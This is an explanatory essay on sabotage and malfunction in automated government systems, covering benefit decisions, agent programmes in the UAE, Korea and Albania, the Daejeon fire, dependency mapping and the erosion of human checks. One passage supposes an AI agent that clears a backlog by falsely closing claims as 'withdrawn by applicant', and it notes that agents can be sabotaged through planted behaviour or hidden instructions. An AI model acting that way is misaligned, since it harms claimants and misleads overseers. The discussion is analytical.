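# Sabotage and malfunction in automated government systems that whole populations trust

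## What a trusted automated authority is and how it can fail

An automated authority is a computer system whose outputs take effect as official decisions, with no person deciding most cases. Such systems assess taxes, pay benefits, confirm identities, grant permits and count votes. Governments use them because they are quick and cheap, and because they treat like cases alike. People mostly accept the decisions because they have no practical way to check them and usually no reason to try. Because of this trust, a single mistake in the system or deliberate change to it can affect a whole population before anyone able to act knows that something is wrong. The time between the first wrong decision and that discovery is the detection lag, and the number of people harmed depends heavily on it.

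### A benefit claim from start to finish

An imaginary housing allowance pays 400 a month, from which the agency deducts 30 per cent of any monthly earnings above 1,000.

A woman who earns 1,400 a month applies online for a benefit. The system matches her login to an entry in the population register to check her identity, and pulls her address, household and earnings from registries, which are official records that other systems treat as true. She doesn't have to submit a payslip, which is much of the appeal, so nobody at the agency sees one. The system calculates her payment as 400 − 0.3 × (1,400 − 1,000) = 280, sends a payment order to the treasury and records her as a recipient. Other systems may use that record, for instance to grant her children free school meals. She receives a notice and can appeal if she disagrees with it, and an official may then open her file for the first time.

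Suppose her employer's payroll software counts a one-off bonus of 1,000 as regular monthly earnings. The registry then shows 2,400, the formula gives −20, and the system pays nothing. The identity check worked, the arithmetic is correct, and the refusal arrives on time and looks like any other. Unless the notice includes the 2,400 figure, she cannot see what to dispute. An appeals officer who checks her claim against the same registry will find the same figure and turn her down again. Redress means finding the people harmed, reversing the decisions and compensating them. It has to start from evidence outside the system, in her case the payslip.

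### Fixed rules, scores and agents

A fixed rule determines the allowance, so the same inputs always give the same result, and a lawyer can compare the formula with the statute. An error in the rule affects all claimants with the same inputs equally. If a programmer types 0.5 where the law has 0.3, every claimant with earnings of 1,400 gets 200 instead of 280. Many people are affected, but once someone works out what went wrong in one case, the agency can recompute all the others.

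A statistical scoring system instead uses past cases to estimate how likely it is that, for example, a claim is fraudulent, and the agency picks a threshold above which payment stops. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and that the model flags 90 per cent of the fraudulent claims and 5 per cent of the honest ones. The system would stop 900 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones. It would make thousands of wrong decisions while working as designed, so one wrong decision is weak evidence that anything has broken. An auditor has to look at rates across many claims, and needs an independent way to learn which flagged claims were honest.

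AI agents go further because they take actions. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) describes systems of co-ordinated agents that break a task into steps and use other tools and systems to reach a goal, while a person sets the goal and the boundaries but does not direct each step. In the housing example, an agent might read the woman's message, query the registry, write to her employer about a missing document, and order the payment. An agent may take different routes through two similar claims, so a reviewer who reruns a case may not reproduce the error. Some effects, such as a letter sent or a record altered, also happen before there is a final decision to review. Real systems will often be mixtures, since an agent can call a fixed rule for the amount and a score for the fraud risk.

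### Accident or intention, outage or silence

Whatever the technology, it matters whether someone intended a failure and whether anyone can see it. A malfunction is an unintended failure in rules, data, software, hardware, a model or a building. Sabotage is a failure that someone causes on purpose, whether an outsider, an insider, a supplier or the people in charge. An outage is visible to everyone because the system stops, while in a silent failure the system keeps running and issues wrong decisions that look normal. Malfunctions and sabotage have each caused both outages and silent failures.

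| | Outage | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Malfunction** | A fire at a state data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, in 2025 took hundreds of government systems offline | Australia's Robodebt scheme raised false welfare debts by averaging people's annual income |
| **Sabotage** | A cyberattack in 2022 led Albania to shut down its online public services | A security official at the association behind several US multi-state lotteries planted code that made certain draws predictable |

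Security engineers have two older terms that cover part of this, availability and integrity. Availability means that a system and its data are there when people need them. Integrity means that the data and software are complete and correct, and that nobody has altered them without authority. An outage is a loss of availability, and a silent failure is usually a loss of integrity, though that term does not fit every case neatly. If a ministry properly approves and installs a formula that misstates the law, the decisions will be wrong, but a check for unauthorised changes will find nothing.

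Availability and integrity also need to be measured separately, because an agency can report 99.9 per cent uptime for a year in which it underpaid every claimant. Staff know to start the fallback, a slower way of doing the work, often by hand, during an outage, but nobody starts it during a silent failure. An agency that suspects the system is making wrong decisions can switch it off, giving up availability to protect integrity, but officials may be slow to do this when the disruption is certain and the error is only suspected.

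Intention is harder to establish than visibility, because accidents and sabotage can have the same effect. In the earlier example, a tired programmer could have typed 0.5 in place of 0.3, but so could someone who wanted claimants to lose money, and a saboteur has every reason to choose a change that looks like a mistake. The change log records which account made the change but not the motive, and a thief may have been using the account. Mistakes can also look like attacks, for example when a faulty update deletes records in bulk at three in the morning. An accidental error can also lead to intentional harm if officials learn of it and let it continue.

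An AI agent that exceeds its instructions does not fit neatly into these categories. Suppose a manager tells an agent to clear a backlog of claims by Friday, and the agent closes the incomplete ones as "withdrawn by applicant". The conduct has a goal and a method, and in the logs it may resemble an insider's fraud. But no human wanted it, so under the definitions above it is a malfunction of the model. It is sabotage if a person arranged it, either by secretly training the model to behave this way (planted behaviour) or by hiding instructions in a document that the agent would read. Classifying by human intention is practical because an investigator need not settle whether a machine can intend anything. The drawback is that people may expect a "malfunction" to be random, when an agent pursuing a goal can keep trying other routes after a control blocks the first one.

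### How far governments have gone

Governments were making fully automated decisions before AI agents existed. Since 2017, Germany's Fiscal Code has allowed tax offices to issue assessments entirely by machine when nothing in the case calls for an official. The tax return must include a field where taxpayers can explain why a person should look at it. The agent programmes that have drawn the most attention, in the United Arab Emirates, South Korea and Albania, have progressed much less than their announcements suggest. By early December 2026, the agents and assistants that these governments had described as operating were mostly advising the public, helping staff or fetching documents.

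The Emirati plan is the most ambitious. On 23 April 2026 the Cabinet announced that AI agents would deliver half of government services within two years. The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, wrote that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time", as The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* reported. Ministries and federal departments would adopt the agents in phases, subject to assessments of performance and impact.

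Sources differ on what "half" covers. A government press release published by Zawya, *UAE Government holds agentic AI workshop with participation of 50 federal entities*, describes half of "sectors, services and operations" moving to agentic models. *UAE government launches partnerships to build Agentic AI expertise across federal government* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, instead refers to "models supported by Agentic AI". A clerk who decides claims with help from an AI assistant would satisfy the second wording, but that arrangement is not an automated authority.

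The first agents, which the government launched in May, were closer to the clerk's assistant. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) describes four: one supports procurement teams, one helps verify data for tax audits, one gives service staff quick access to information, and one manages IT services and assists technicians. As described, none of them issues decisions to the public. At the workshop, according to Zawya, officials from across the federal government were still mapping which operations to convert. Their ten areas included procurement, legislative affairs and internal audit, which is one of the functions that would ordinarily check the rest.

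On 25 November 2026 the Cabinet approved a full strategy and a shared platform called FedAI, on which federal bodies are to develop and run their agents. Emarat Al Youm's *حكومة الإمارات تعلن الدفعة الأولى من شركاء منظومة الذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد* names its 17 first partners, among them Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Oracle, IBM, Cohere and the Emirati company G42. The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) quotes Sheikh Mohammed calling the platform "unified, secure and sovereign". Because FedAI has several model suppliers, a defect in one model need not affect every ministry, but a defect in the layer that all ministries share might. FedAI would then be a single point of failure, a part whose failure alone makes the whole system fail. Whether it becomes one depends on how well the platform isolates each ministry's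 agents from the others'.

The strategy also has numerical targets, according to Gokulan in *UAE's next AI leap*: at least 90 per cent of agentic systems inside secure government infrastructure, operations that take at least 50 per cent less time, and a 90 per cent improvement in the quality and accuracy of government outputs. The accuracy target means little without a baseline and a definition of an error, and Gokulan gives neither. Mira, an assistant meant to let residents deal with government in their own words, is due in March 2027.

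On 9 March 2026 South Korea's interior ministry began a pilot of AI Government24, which adds conversational search to the national services portal. Asia Today's *말로 하는 민원서류 발급”…‘AI정부24’ 연말 본격 도입* gives the ministry's count of 28.48 million cumulative users and 30.46 million queries in roughly the first three months. Short keywords made up 93 per cent of the queries, so most people were using the new service like the old search box. The pilot recommends services and explains how to apply for them, but it does not decide who qualifies.

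Even advice can fail in both of the ways described above, as a reporter's trial in The Dong-Ilbo's *이사할 때 필요한 서류 알려줘” 정부24, AI로 얼마나 편해졌을까* (2026) illustrates. The button for reading answers aloud produced an error message, so that failure was obvious. A question about childbirth support in Seoul's Mapo district produced a fluent answer that listed two services but left out national benefits for new parents, such as the parental allowance. A parent who did not already know about the allowance would have had no reason to suspect a gap. Each answer carried a reliability grade and a warning that the search can make mistakes, which helps readers who are willing to check but doesn't identify the missing benefit.

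Korea's next step is closer to an official act, since the ministry intends to let an agent issue documents from the end of 2026, Asia Today reports. The agent would need only a conversation and an identity check, with no form, and would begin with popular items such as resident registration extracts and land records. A separate assistant that the ministry offers with the internet company Naver already handles about 100 types of document and 1,200 kinds of booking by chat, according to Seoul Shinmun's *“대출 서류 떼줘” 한마디면 AI국민비서가 알아서 척척* (2026). Issuing an extract takes little judgement, because the agent passes on what a registry holds. But a bank may rely on the extract when making a loan, so one issued for the wrong person or from a corrupted record would do real harm.

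Teams led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao are due to open public AI services on 15 December, with agent functions that link to government systems (*AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15*, The Korea Times, 2026). The South Korean government also plans to offer Government24 and its other main public services through a single AI interface from 2027, according to 박's *복지·세금도 AI가 24시간 상담…2027년 ‘AI국민비서’ 도입* (2026).

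Albania's Diella has a minister's title but the least settled role of the systems discussed here. It began in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the state's online services portal, where it guided people to documents that the portal's existing software produced. In September 2025 the government named it Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, and Prime Minister Edi Rama promised public tenders entirely free of corruption. More than a year later, Diella had yet to take on most of its procurement role. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* describes a planned system in which AI analyses risk and prepares documentation, while Diella manages a virtual file on every business. These files would effectively form a registry, and a wrong entry could affect a firm in one tender after another. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an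 undated government notice, reports that the economy minister aims to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year.

Accounts of Diella's present work conflict. *Ministryně bez těla a bez emocí*, an article in the Czech magazine Respekt, says Diella already assesses public contracts, and adds without details that its makers have been accused of corruption. The Albanian government's statements are a better guide to what the system has authority to do, and they are mostly about the future. In November 2026 Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, to handle a range of procurement processes. He also said the process would be "manually auditable" and would not be "closed off on Diella's screen", according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*. If Albania keeps to that, a losing bidder will be able to go through the record page by page, which the woman with the misreported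 bonus could not do.

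## Finding the parts on which everything depends

A dependency map lists the decisions people cannot do without and, for each one, everything that has to work for the decision to be right and arrive on time. An agency draws one to find its single points of failure before an accident or an attack exposes them. The map has to start with the decision and work backwards, because the inventory of computers that most agencies have would miss systems outside government. The woman with the misreported bonus, for example, lost her allowance because of her employer's payroll software.

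### Drawing the map

The first entry should be something a claimant would recognise, such as "pay this month's housing allowance" rather than "benefits platform". The analyst then asks what that payment needs, what each of those things needs, and so on, stopping only at parts the agency can replace or has to accept, such as the national grid. For example, the payment needs an earnings figure, which comes from a registry, which runs on servers, which need power and cooling.

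Next, the analyst works out on paper what would happen if each part were missing, and then what would happen if it were present but wrong. Someone who does only the first will find the outages but miss the silent failures. The table applies both tests to the imaginary allowance, using illustrative waiting times.

| Part | If it is gone | If it is there but wrong | How long claimants can wait |
|---|---|---|---|
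| Building, power, cooling | All decisions and payments stop | Little; this part usually fails openly | Until the rent is due |
| Earnings and population registries | No new claims | Wrong amounts and refusals that look correct | Days, if the agency can repeat last month's payment |
| Shared login | Nobody can apply or appeal online, at this agency or any other | A stranger can act as the claimant | Days, less for anyone facing a deadline |
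| Common model or supplier | Fraud scoring stops | Similar claimants lose money at every agency that uses the model | Weeks, if claims can go through unscored |
| Update channel | No repairs to software | A bad update reaches every server as a legitimate one | Weeks, unless a known hole needs closing |
| Administrator keys | Staff cannot restart or repair anything | The holder can change rules, records and logs | Until something else breaks |
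| Appeal route | Errors stand | Appeals officers confirm the error from the same registry | Until the eviction date |

The time between a failure and the harm it causes depends on the date, so the analyst should record the worst day of the year for a failure. A payment system that fails on the 2nd of the month may do no harm until the 28th.

A long chain of parts is also less reliable than any one of them. Suppose a decision needs ten parts, each of which works 99.9 per cent of the time, and their failures are unrelated. All ten are working at once 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 99.0 per cent of the time. Claimants therefore cannot get decisions during about 87 hours of the year, although each part is down for only about nine.

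The map should name the people who currently hold administrator keys, who may not be the people who ought to hold them. SBS's *공공시스템 '모의 해킹' 해보니* (2026) reports that South Korean auditors found several public systems, including the main social security one, had left former employees' access rights in place. The map should also include monitoring. Before a South Korean government network outage in 2023, an equipment alert went unnoticed for nearly seven hours because staff had switched off the alert window, according to Asia Business Daily's *Went on Vacation Despite Knowing of Network Outage*.

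A finished map has far more parts than anyone can protect equally, so the agency must rank them. South Korea used to rank its systems largely by number of users. Since April 2026 it has scored them 70 per cent on public impact and 10 per cent each on how far a failure spreads, whether a substitute exists and how many people use the system, according to ZDNet Korea's *재난에도 행정 멈춤 없다* (2026). That is a clear improvement, but a weighted sum can still undervalue systems that the public never sees but other systems depend on. In an invented example, graders give a data exchange between agencies 20 out of 100 for impact, 100 each for spread and lack of substitutes, and nothing for users, so it scores 14 + 10 + 10 = 34. A popular museum-booking site with 40 for impact, 10 for spread, 10 for lack of substitutes and 100 for users scores 28 + 1 + 1 + 10 = 40. Careful graders would count downstream effects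 as impact, but a simpler safeguard is to give every part the rank of the most urgent decision that depends on it.

### The Daejeon fire

The National Information Resources Service runs data centres for South Korean ministries. On the evening of 26 September 2025, workers at its Daejeon centre were moving lithium-ion batteries from a fifth-floor server room to the basement to reduce the risk of fire. A former official told a task force of the National AI Strategy Committee that the centre had opened in 2005 with a separate basement battery room, but put batteries beside the servers after the government adopted a shared cloud in 2012 (*AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향*, 2026).

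The Board of Audit and Inspection, the state auditor, published its findings on 7 September 2026. Two firms with no registration for electrical work had dismantled the racks under an illegal chain of subcontracts. They cut the power to only one of eight racks and did not insulate the cables properly, according to The Herald Business's *감사원 “국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재… 무등록 업체 불법 시공”* (2026). Financial News' *BAI* (2026) reports that the auditors presume sparks between two racks started the fire. Staff then asked firefighters to hold back water because they feared it would damage the computers, and spraying began at 23:13, three hours into the fire.

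The fire burned out one server room and destroyed 96 systems, according to Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025). But between 02:50 and 06:20 the next morning the centre shut down all 709 of its systems, so roughly 600 stopped even though their own servers had survived. The committee's timeline of the recovery shows that these systems shared cooling, network and security equipment. Engineers restored the cooling on the lower floors at 05:30 on 28 September and the network and security equipment at 11:25, and began bringing systems back only at 20:00. A map that traced each system only to its own server would have missed this shared equipment.

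People could not use the Government24 portal or mobile identity cards, and had trouble using postal services and booking cremations, according to Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days*. Public procurement also stopped. People can wait much longer for some of these services than for others. Two weeks after the fire, only nine of the national statistics agency's 16 public systems were running, which inconvenienced researchers, but a bereaved family needs a cremation slot within days.

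Some decisions could still be made because there was another way to make them. The portal could no longer issue certificates of immigration status or nationality, so the Justice Ministry sent applicants to local immigration offices and waived the fee. A map of dependencies would show that these certificates depend on the portal for convenience and on the immigration records for their content, which matters when deciding what to protect first.

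The backups offered much less protection than their number suggested. Of the 709 systems, 54 (7.6 per cent) had a disaster recovery system, a prepared way to resume service from another copy, and staff used seven of those. 김수진 (2026), in *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'*, reports that 237 of 690 backup facilities were in the same room as the original. The Herald Business gives 237 of the 709 systems, which is also about a third. A copy in the same room helps when a disk fails, but a fire can destroy it along with the original. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several supposedly separate safeguards at once.

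The centre had kept no backup of G-Drive, the shared storage for officials' working documents, because its files were large and unstructured. About 191,000 officials at 74 agencies lost what they had saved there, according to Asia Business Daily. Working files may hold the only explanation of why an official ruled as he did, which an appeal may later need. But an analyst could easily have ranked G-Drive low in importance because it made no decisions about anyone.

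Some of the things people needed during the emergency had failed with everything else. Officials lost their email and turned to private messaging apps. Mobile entry passes did not work at the government office in Seoul because of the fire in Daejeon, according to a notice there. 김수진 reports that the emergency manual was on a PC. A map should therefore include recovery as one more decision, with its own list of needs. If engineers can repair the shared login only by logging in through it, the agency needs a separate way in.

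The agency also had no recovery targets for each grade of system, so staff began with the worst-damaged rooms. Financial News reports that 12 of the 58 highest-priority systems took more than three weeks to return, and ten of those took more than four. Priority still had some effect, with 77.5 per cent of grade 1 systems back by 15 October, against 43.6 per cent of all systems, according to Asia Business Daily's *309 National Information Resources Service Systems Restored After Fire*. But the grades were poor, since some systems with few users but a large effect on people's lives had low grades and came back late.

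All of this required only ordinary foresight. One of the centre's tenants told the committee's task force that it had asked for disaster recovery for a grade 1 system in March 2024, and that the agency replied a month later that it could not build any until it had settled its policy. In May 2024 the centre refused a fire safety inspection, saying that server rooms were a security zone. The task force also heard that responsibilities were unclear because the agency ran the infrastructure while ministries ran the services. A map drawn by either side alone would have covered only that side's part.

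### Why the counts disagree

Reports on the fire give several sets of figures. *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected* (Lee, 2025) reported that, three days after the fire, officials said 96 core systems were directly damaged and recovery could take up to a month. Data that a legislator released on 1 October covered 647 systems at the centre, of which 28 had standby servers and 19 had replicated storage. By 15 October the official total was 709. The earlier list had missed 62 systems, which is a good reason to keep a current inventory outside the building it describes, on paper if necessary. ZDNet Korea (2026) later wrote that some 7,000 systems had halted, but this matches no official count and is probably an error.

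Full restoration took 95 days, but 693 systems were running again in Daejeon by 14 November, 49 days after the fire. The other 16 had to move to a cloud at the Daegu centre, and the last of them returned by 30 December.

Estimates of the loss vary most. The agency estimated 59.7 billion won from the market value of what burned and 107 billion from its replacement cost. The Korean Association for Public Administration, which the auditors commissioned to do a separate analysis, estimated 351.1 billion. The Herald Business breaks this down into 101.7 billion of direct damage and 249.4 billion of indirect losses, such as destroyed work data, officials' lost productivity and the public's time. Most of the total therefore depends on assumptions about what an hour of waiting is worth. The true figure could be well above or below 351.1 billion, but the 59.7 billion estimate leaves out almost all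 of the harm to the public, and an agency that budgets from it will spend too little on prevention.

### The recovery targets of October 2026

By August 2026 the interior ministry had regraded 15,033 public systems by their effect on people's lives. ZDNet Korea's *국정자원 화재 재발 막는다* (2026) describes how a committee raised or lowered many of the grades agencies had requested. In the February plan, experts had given the infectious-disease control system as an example of the second grade, A2, but by August it was in the top grade, A1. On 2 October the ministry set out the targets and the timetable.

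| Grade | Systems (August 2026) | Target for restoring service | Planned method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, core to the state | 73 | Within 1 hour | The same system running in two data centres |
| A2, essential to the public | 157 | 3–12 hours | A standby system, ready to take over |
| A3, important to administration | 671 | 1–5 days | Replicated data, restored on other servers |
| A4, general | 14,132 | Within 3 weeks | Backup copies at another site |

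By October the top grade had grown to 76 systems, including the resident register, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems*. Thirteen urgent systems in Daejeon come first. One of them manages donated organs, tissue and blood, and ordinary citizens never open it.

Most systems have yet to meet their targets. The thirteen should have full recovery arrangements by mid-2027, the other A1 and A2 systems in Daejeon by 2028, and those in the Gwangju and Daegu centres by 2030, as 김지나 reports in *국정자원 대전센터 2030년 폐쇄…정부 정보시스템 재해복구체계 전면 강화*. The Daejeon centre is to close by 2030. Agencies must switch A1 and A2 services over to their recovery systems once a year as a drill. That rule may prove more valuable than the targets, because few of the 54 recovery systems were used in 2025.

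Much of the delay is due to cost. The committee's plan for 2026 budgeted 212 billion won to run 13 systems in two places at once, or about 16.3 billion each. It budgeted 94 billion to replicate the data of 121 others, or under 0.8 billion each. Running a system in two places costs roughly twenty times as much as replicating its data, so the government can afford it for only a few systems, and choosing the wrong one is expensive.

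Distance is another constraint. Two centres that process the same transactions must stay synchronised, and the ministry told the task force that recovery time approaches zero only when they are within about 50 kilometres of each other. Hwang Gyu-cheol, the official in charge, said that running both at once becomes impossible over long distances, according to 세계일보's *국정자원 화재 1년…"내년 말까지 대규모 장애 복구기반 마련*. But an earthquake or a regional blackout could hit two centres that close together. A government that wants protection against both a fire at one centre and a regional disaster needs a second centre nearby for fast recovery, as well as a copy farther away.

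All four targets concern outages. Live replication does not protect against silent failures and can make them worse, because a wrong entry in the register reaches the twin within moments. Only an older copy still holds the right value. In its definitions, the committee recognises that replication does not replace backup and calls for separate copies as well. How far back those copies should go depends on how long errors usually stay hidden, which is much harder to estimate than the time needed to restart a server.

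### The map applied to a shared platform for agents

Suppose a government runs AI agents for 40 services on one national platform, similar in outline to the Emirati FedAI but with invented details. Two suppliers provide the models, with 28 services using model A and 12 using model B. A single permission service gives every agent the credentials it needs to read or change a registry, and one update channel delivers new instructions and tools to all the agents.

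In a paper exercise, removing model A stops 28 of the 40 services. They could switch to model B, but only if someone has already tested each agent's instructions and tools with it, since an agent that works well with one model may fail with another. Removing the permission service stops all 40 services, so having a second model supplier reduces the damage from losing one model but doesn't reduce the largest possible failure.

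The other exercise, in which each part is present but wrong, is more worrying. If model A misreads a certain kind of tenancy agreement, all 28 services can repeat the mistake, and if the assistant that sorts appeals also runs on A, it may miss the mistake. Model B may share the error. If the permission service grants write access to an agent that only needs to read, the services keep running and no claimant notices. A bad update could affect all 40 services within minutes. If the platform closes 50,000 cases a day and staff take three days to notice a fault, they will have 150,000 cases to re-examine.

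The map should also cover the people who repair the platform. One of the first four agents in the Emirates manages IT services. If such an agent runs on the platform it helps to maintain, technicians need tools that work without the platform, and practice in using them. The map should include the administrator keys too. A government that puts 40 services on one platform should at least ensure that no single account can change an agent's instructions, approve the change and edit the log.

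### One centre or many

Daejeon seems to be a reason to spread systems out. But the usual argument for concentrating them is that good security staff are scarce and one team can fix a fault everywhere at once, and some evidence supports it. Auditors found antivirus software on only 374 of 17,073 servers (2.2 per cent) at five South Korean research institutes. The institutes pointed out that the software was not mandatory. The auditors scanned 251 servers and found malware on 21, Seoul Shinmun reports. These institutes do not decide who gets benefits, but many small offices that do would probably manage their servers no better.

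Centralising systems does not guarantee good staff. The agency behind the Daejeon centre had some 300 officials and depended on about 1,000 contractors, and a former official told the task force that the agency's pay made it hard to recruit able people. Large systems are not reliably secure either. Auditors had friendly hackers attack seven public systems, chosen from 123 because they held so much personal data, and the hackers found a way to take data from all seven. None of these audits compares central and local systems doing the same job, so they do not show which fails more often.

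Suppose 10 million people depend either on one centre with a 1 per cent chance of a serious outage each year, or on ten equal sites with a 2 per cent chance each because their staff are less capable. Outages would affect an average of 100,000 people a year with the centre and 200,000 with the sites. The centre looks better by this measure, and the number of sites does not change the average.

If clerks can serve 1 million people by hand during an outage, a failure of the centre leaves 9 million without service, an average of 90,000 a year. The clerks can cover everyone when one small site fails, so people go without service only if several sites fail together. Even if all the outages in a year overlap, the average is about 17,000. On these assumptions, each small site could fail nearly five times as often as the centre before dispersal became the worse choice.

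That result depends on the sites failing for separate reasons. In June 2025, 69.5 per cent of the facilities running South Korea's top two grades of system had not separated their batteries from other equipment, according to the committee. Spreading Daejeon's servers across those buildings would have exposed them to the same hazard. (A survey in early 2026 found 56 of 1,459 facilities in breach of the new rules, but it covered only lithium batteries and a wider set of sites, so the two figures are not comparable.) Likewise, if ten sites take their software from one update channel, a single bad update can disable them all.

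The advantage that clerks provide also disappears in a silent failure, because nobody knows to call them in. The harm then depends on how often the software is wrong and how long the error lasts, which is a strong argument for a competent central team that can correct every office in a day. Central control is therefore better for software repairs, security standards and the definition of a correct record. Dispersal is better for buildings, power and stored copies, where physical distance separates the causes of failure. It is also better for administrator keys and appeals, where the danger is one person or registry making the final decision.

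South Korea is trying a mixture of this kind, with common grades and rules, several regional centres and more use of private cloud companies. It is moving 50 systems to private clouds in 2026 and plans to move more from 2027. If most of them end up with the same company, the government will depend on that company's control software and administrator accounts instead of on a building in Daejeon, and the ministries will have to map their dependencies again.

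## How public trust removes the checks that catch errors

People notice when an automated government system makes a wrong decision. Claimants read their notices, clerks question odd cases, and appeals officers and judges hear disputes. As these people come to trust the system, they have less reason to check its decisions closely.

Public trust usually removes these checks gradually. A new system gets most things right, so claimants stop comparing its figures with their own papers. Officials who disagree with it find that they are often wrong, and begin to defer to it. The agency sees that its experienced staff change few decisions and doesn't replace them when they leave. Courts rarely hear a successful challenge, so they presume that the records are correct. Eventually nobody keeps separate evidence, and the agency answers a complaint by consulting the system that made the decision. People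 then take the small number of complaints as proof of accuracy and trust the system more. The steps can come in another order, and a court may presume from the first day that a system works.

### Why complaints can fall while errors rise

A simple formula shows how much these steps matter:

useful complaints = wrong decisions × share noticed × share contested × share believed

The share noticed is the fraction of wrong decisions that the people affected recognise as wrong. The share contested is the fraction of these recognised errors that they dispute. The share believed is the fraction of disputes in which someone who can correct the error agrees that the decision was wrong.

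Suppose a system makes 10,000 wrong decisions. If people notice half of them and contest 20 per cent of those, and officials believe half of the people who complain, the agency receives 10,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 500 useful complaints. If each share halves, the agency receives only about 63, although the system is no more accurate. If the number of errors also quadrupled to 40,000, the agency would receive 250 useful complaints and could truthfully report that they had fallen by half.

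The share of errors that are corrected depends on the design of notices and appeals as well as on people's attitudes. *Automated States* (Bednarz and Zalnieriute, 2023) describes debt calculations at Australia's welfare agency that were printed out full of acronyms because they were designed for staff rather than claimants. Internal reviewers had little time and often looked only for basic mistakes, such as whether a claimant had a partner. Tribunal members had the skill to work out what had happened, but they corrected only 0.05 per cent of the errors in the Robodebt scheme, a hundredth of the rate in the first illustration. That figure excludes anything the agency corrected earlier. In a Swedish student welfare programme, by contrast, case officers explained the figures and let people correct them immediately.

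An average also hides which people don't complain. People who receive too little have a reason to complain, while those who receive too much may not find out until the agency wants the money back. Claimants with the least time, money or confidence contest the fewest decisions, so an error that falls mainly on them produces the fewest complaints. Some of them don't trust the system and have given up, but the agency cannot tell this from its complaint figures.

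### Whether officials defer

An official who reviews the system's decisions might catch what claimants miss. Early laboratory work suggested that people with an automated aid become less watchful. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students a simulated flying task. Some had only instruments, and others also had an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed more of the events it failed to flag than students without it. Many also followed its wrong instructions when the instruments contradicted them.

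Research on government decisions has found less automatic deference. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the third with civil servants. Participants made decisions about teachers' jobs after seeing a prediction that they were told came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments. In the second, participants were more likely to follow a prediction that matched an ethnic stereotype, regardless of its source. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because a Dutch scandal over childcare benefits had recently made algorithmic discrimination national news.

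These experiments are good evidence that people don't obey a computer just because it is a computer. They are weaker evidence that officials check its work, because someone who accepts an expert's word without question may accept an algorithm's in the same way. The participants also had no backlog to clear and no manager asking why they hadn't followed the recommendation.

Some officials resist automated systems. When Ontario introduced welfare software that took decisions away from caseworkers, they devised complicated ways around it to regain their discretion, according to Bednarz and Zalnieriute. Much depends on whether the rules let officials disagree with the software. Germany, Switzerland, Greece and Slovenia use statistical tools to estimate who is at risk of long-term unemployment, but leave the caseworker in control. Australia gave caseworkers little scope to override its tool. Such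 tools make systematic mistakes, and a caseworker who notices the pattern can correct the result only if the rules allow it. A study of a Flemish tool found that it was 2.6 times more likely to wrongly class jobseekers born abroad as high risk.

Governments often respond to worries about automated decisions by promising that a person will review each one. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He adds that the promise of review can make a faulty system seem acceptable and shift the blame to front-line staff. He proposes that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works.

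Reviewers often have too little time to check the decisions they approve. A reviewer who must approve 200 decisions in a seven-hour day has 2.1 minutes for each. If comparing a claim with the original payslip takes ten minutes, she can properly check only 42 and must approve the other 158 unchecked. An agency that wants real checks would do better to give her fewer cases, evidence from outside the system, and the authority to change the result.

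### How an agency forgets its own work

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why catching errors gets harder over time. In the industrial plants and aircraft she wrote about, designers automate the routine work and leave a person to watch for trouble and take over when something unusual happens. But people are poor at watching for rare events, and their skills fade without practice. Operators therefore take over with less recent experience than they had before automation, in situations harder than the ones the machine could handle. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant still have skills they learned from doing the work manually, which their successors never acquire.

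The same can happen in a benefits office. The first reviewers remember how to work out an award from the statute and the claimant's papers, so they notice strange results. Later recruits may know only what the system shows them. If a government tests human oversight in the first year, it is testing people who learned the work before automation, and the results may no longer hold in the tenth year.

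In the earlier comparison of one data centre with ten sites, clerks could serve 1 million people by hand. If this takes 1,000 clerks, 12 per cent leave each year, and the agency replaces none of those who leave, about 528 remain after five years and 279 after ten. Those 279 could serve only 279,000 people, even if they had kept in practice.

Automation can also make up for lost skills for a while. Bednarz and Zalnieriute describe how early computer systems at the Australian agency guarded against the worst errors while the agency cut staff drastically and lost much of its higher-level expertise. The cuts seemed safe because the computers were preventing those errors. But an agency in that position has fewer people who could tell when a later system had stopped preventing them.

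### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999, the British Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. The subpostmasters who ran those branches were answerable for any shortfall. Defects in the software made money appear to be missing when it was not. Horizon was not quite an automated authority, because people decided whom to prosecute, but they treated its figures as fact. According to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*, prosecutors wrongly charged around 1,000 people. Some went to prison or were ruined, others were shunned by their communities, and some took their own lives.

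The Post Office could bring private prosecutions without the police or the Crown Prosecution Service, so it was the supposed victim, the prosecutor and the owner of the records. Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage* says that courts convicted an average of six subpostmasters or staff a year before Horizon, and that the prosecution rate later rose by 766 per cent, which implies roughly 52 a year. Because the rise coincided with a new computer system, someone independent should have tested the system before assuming that so many subpostmasters were dishonest. The rise did not by itself prove a fault, since a better accounting system might expose thefts that the old one missed.

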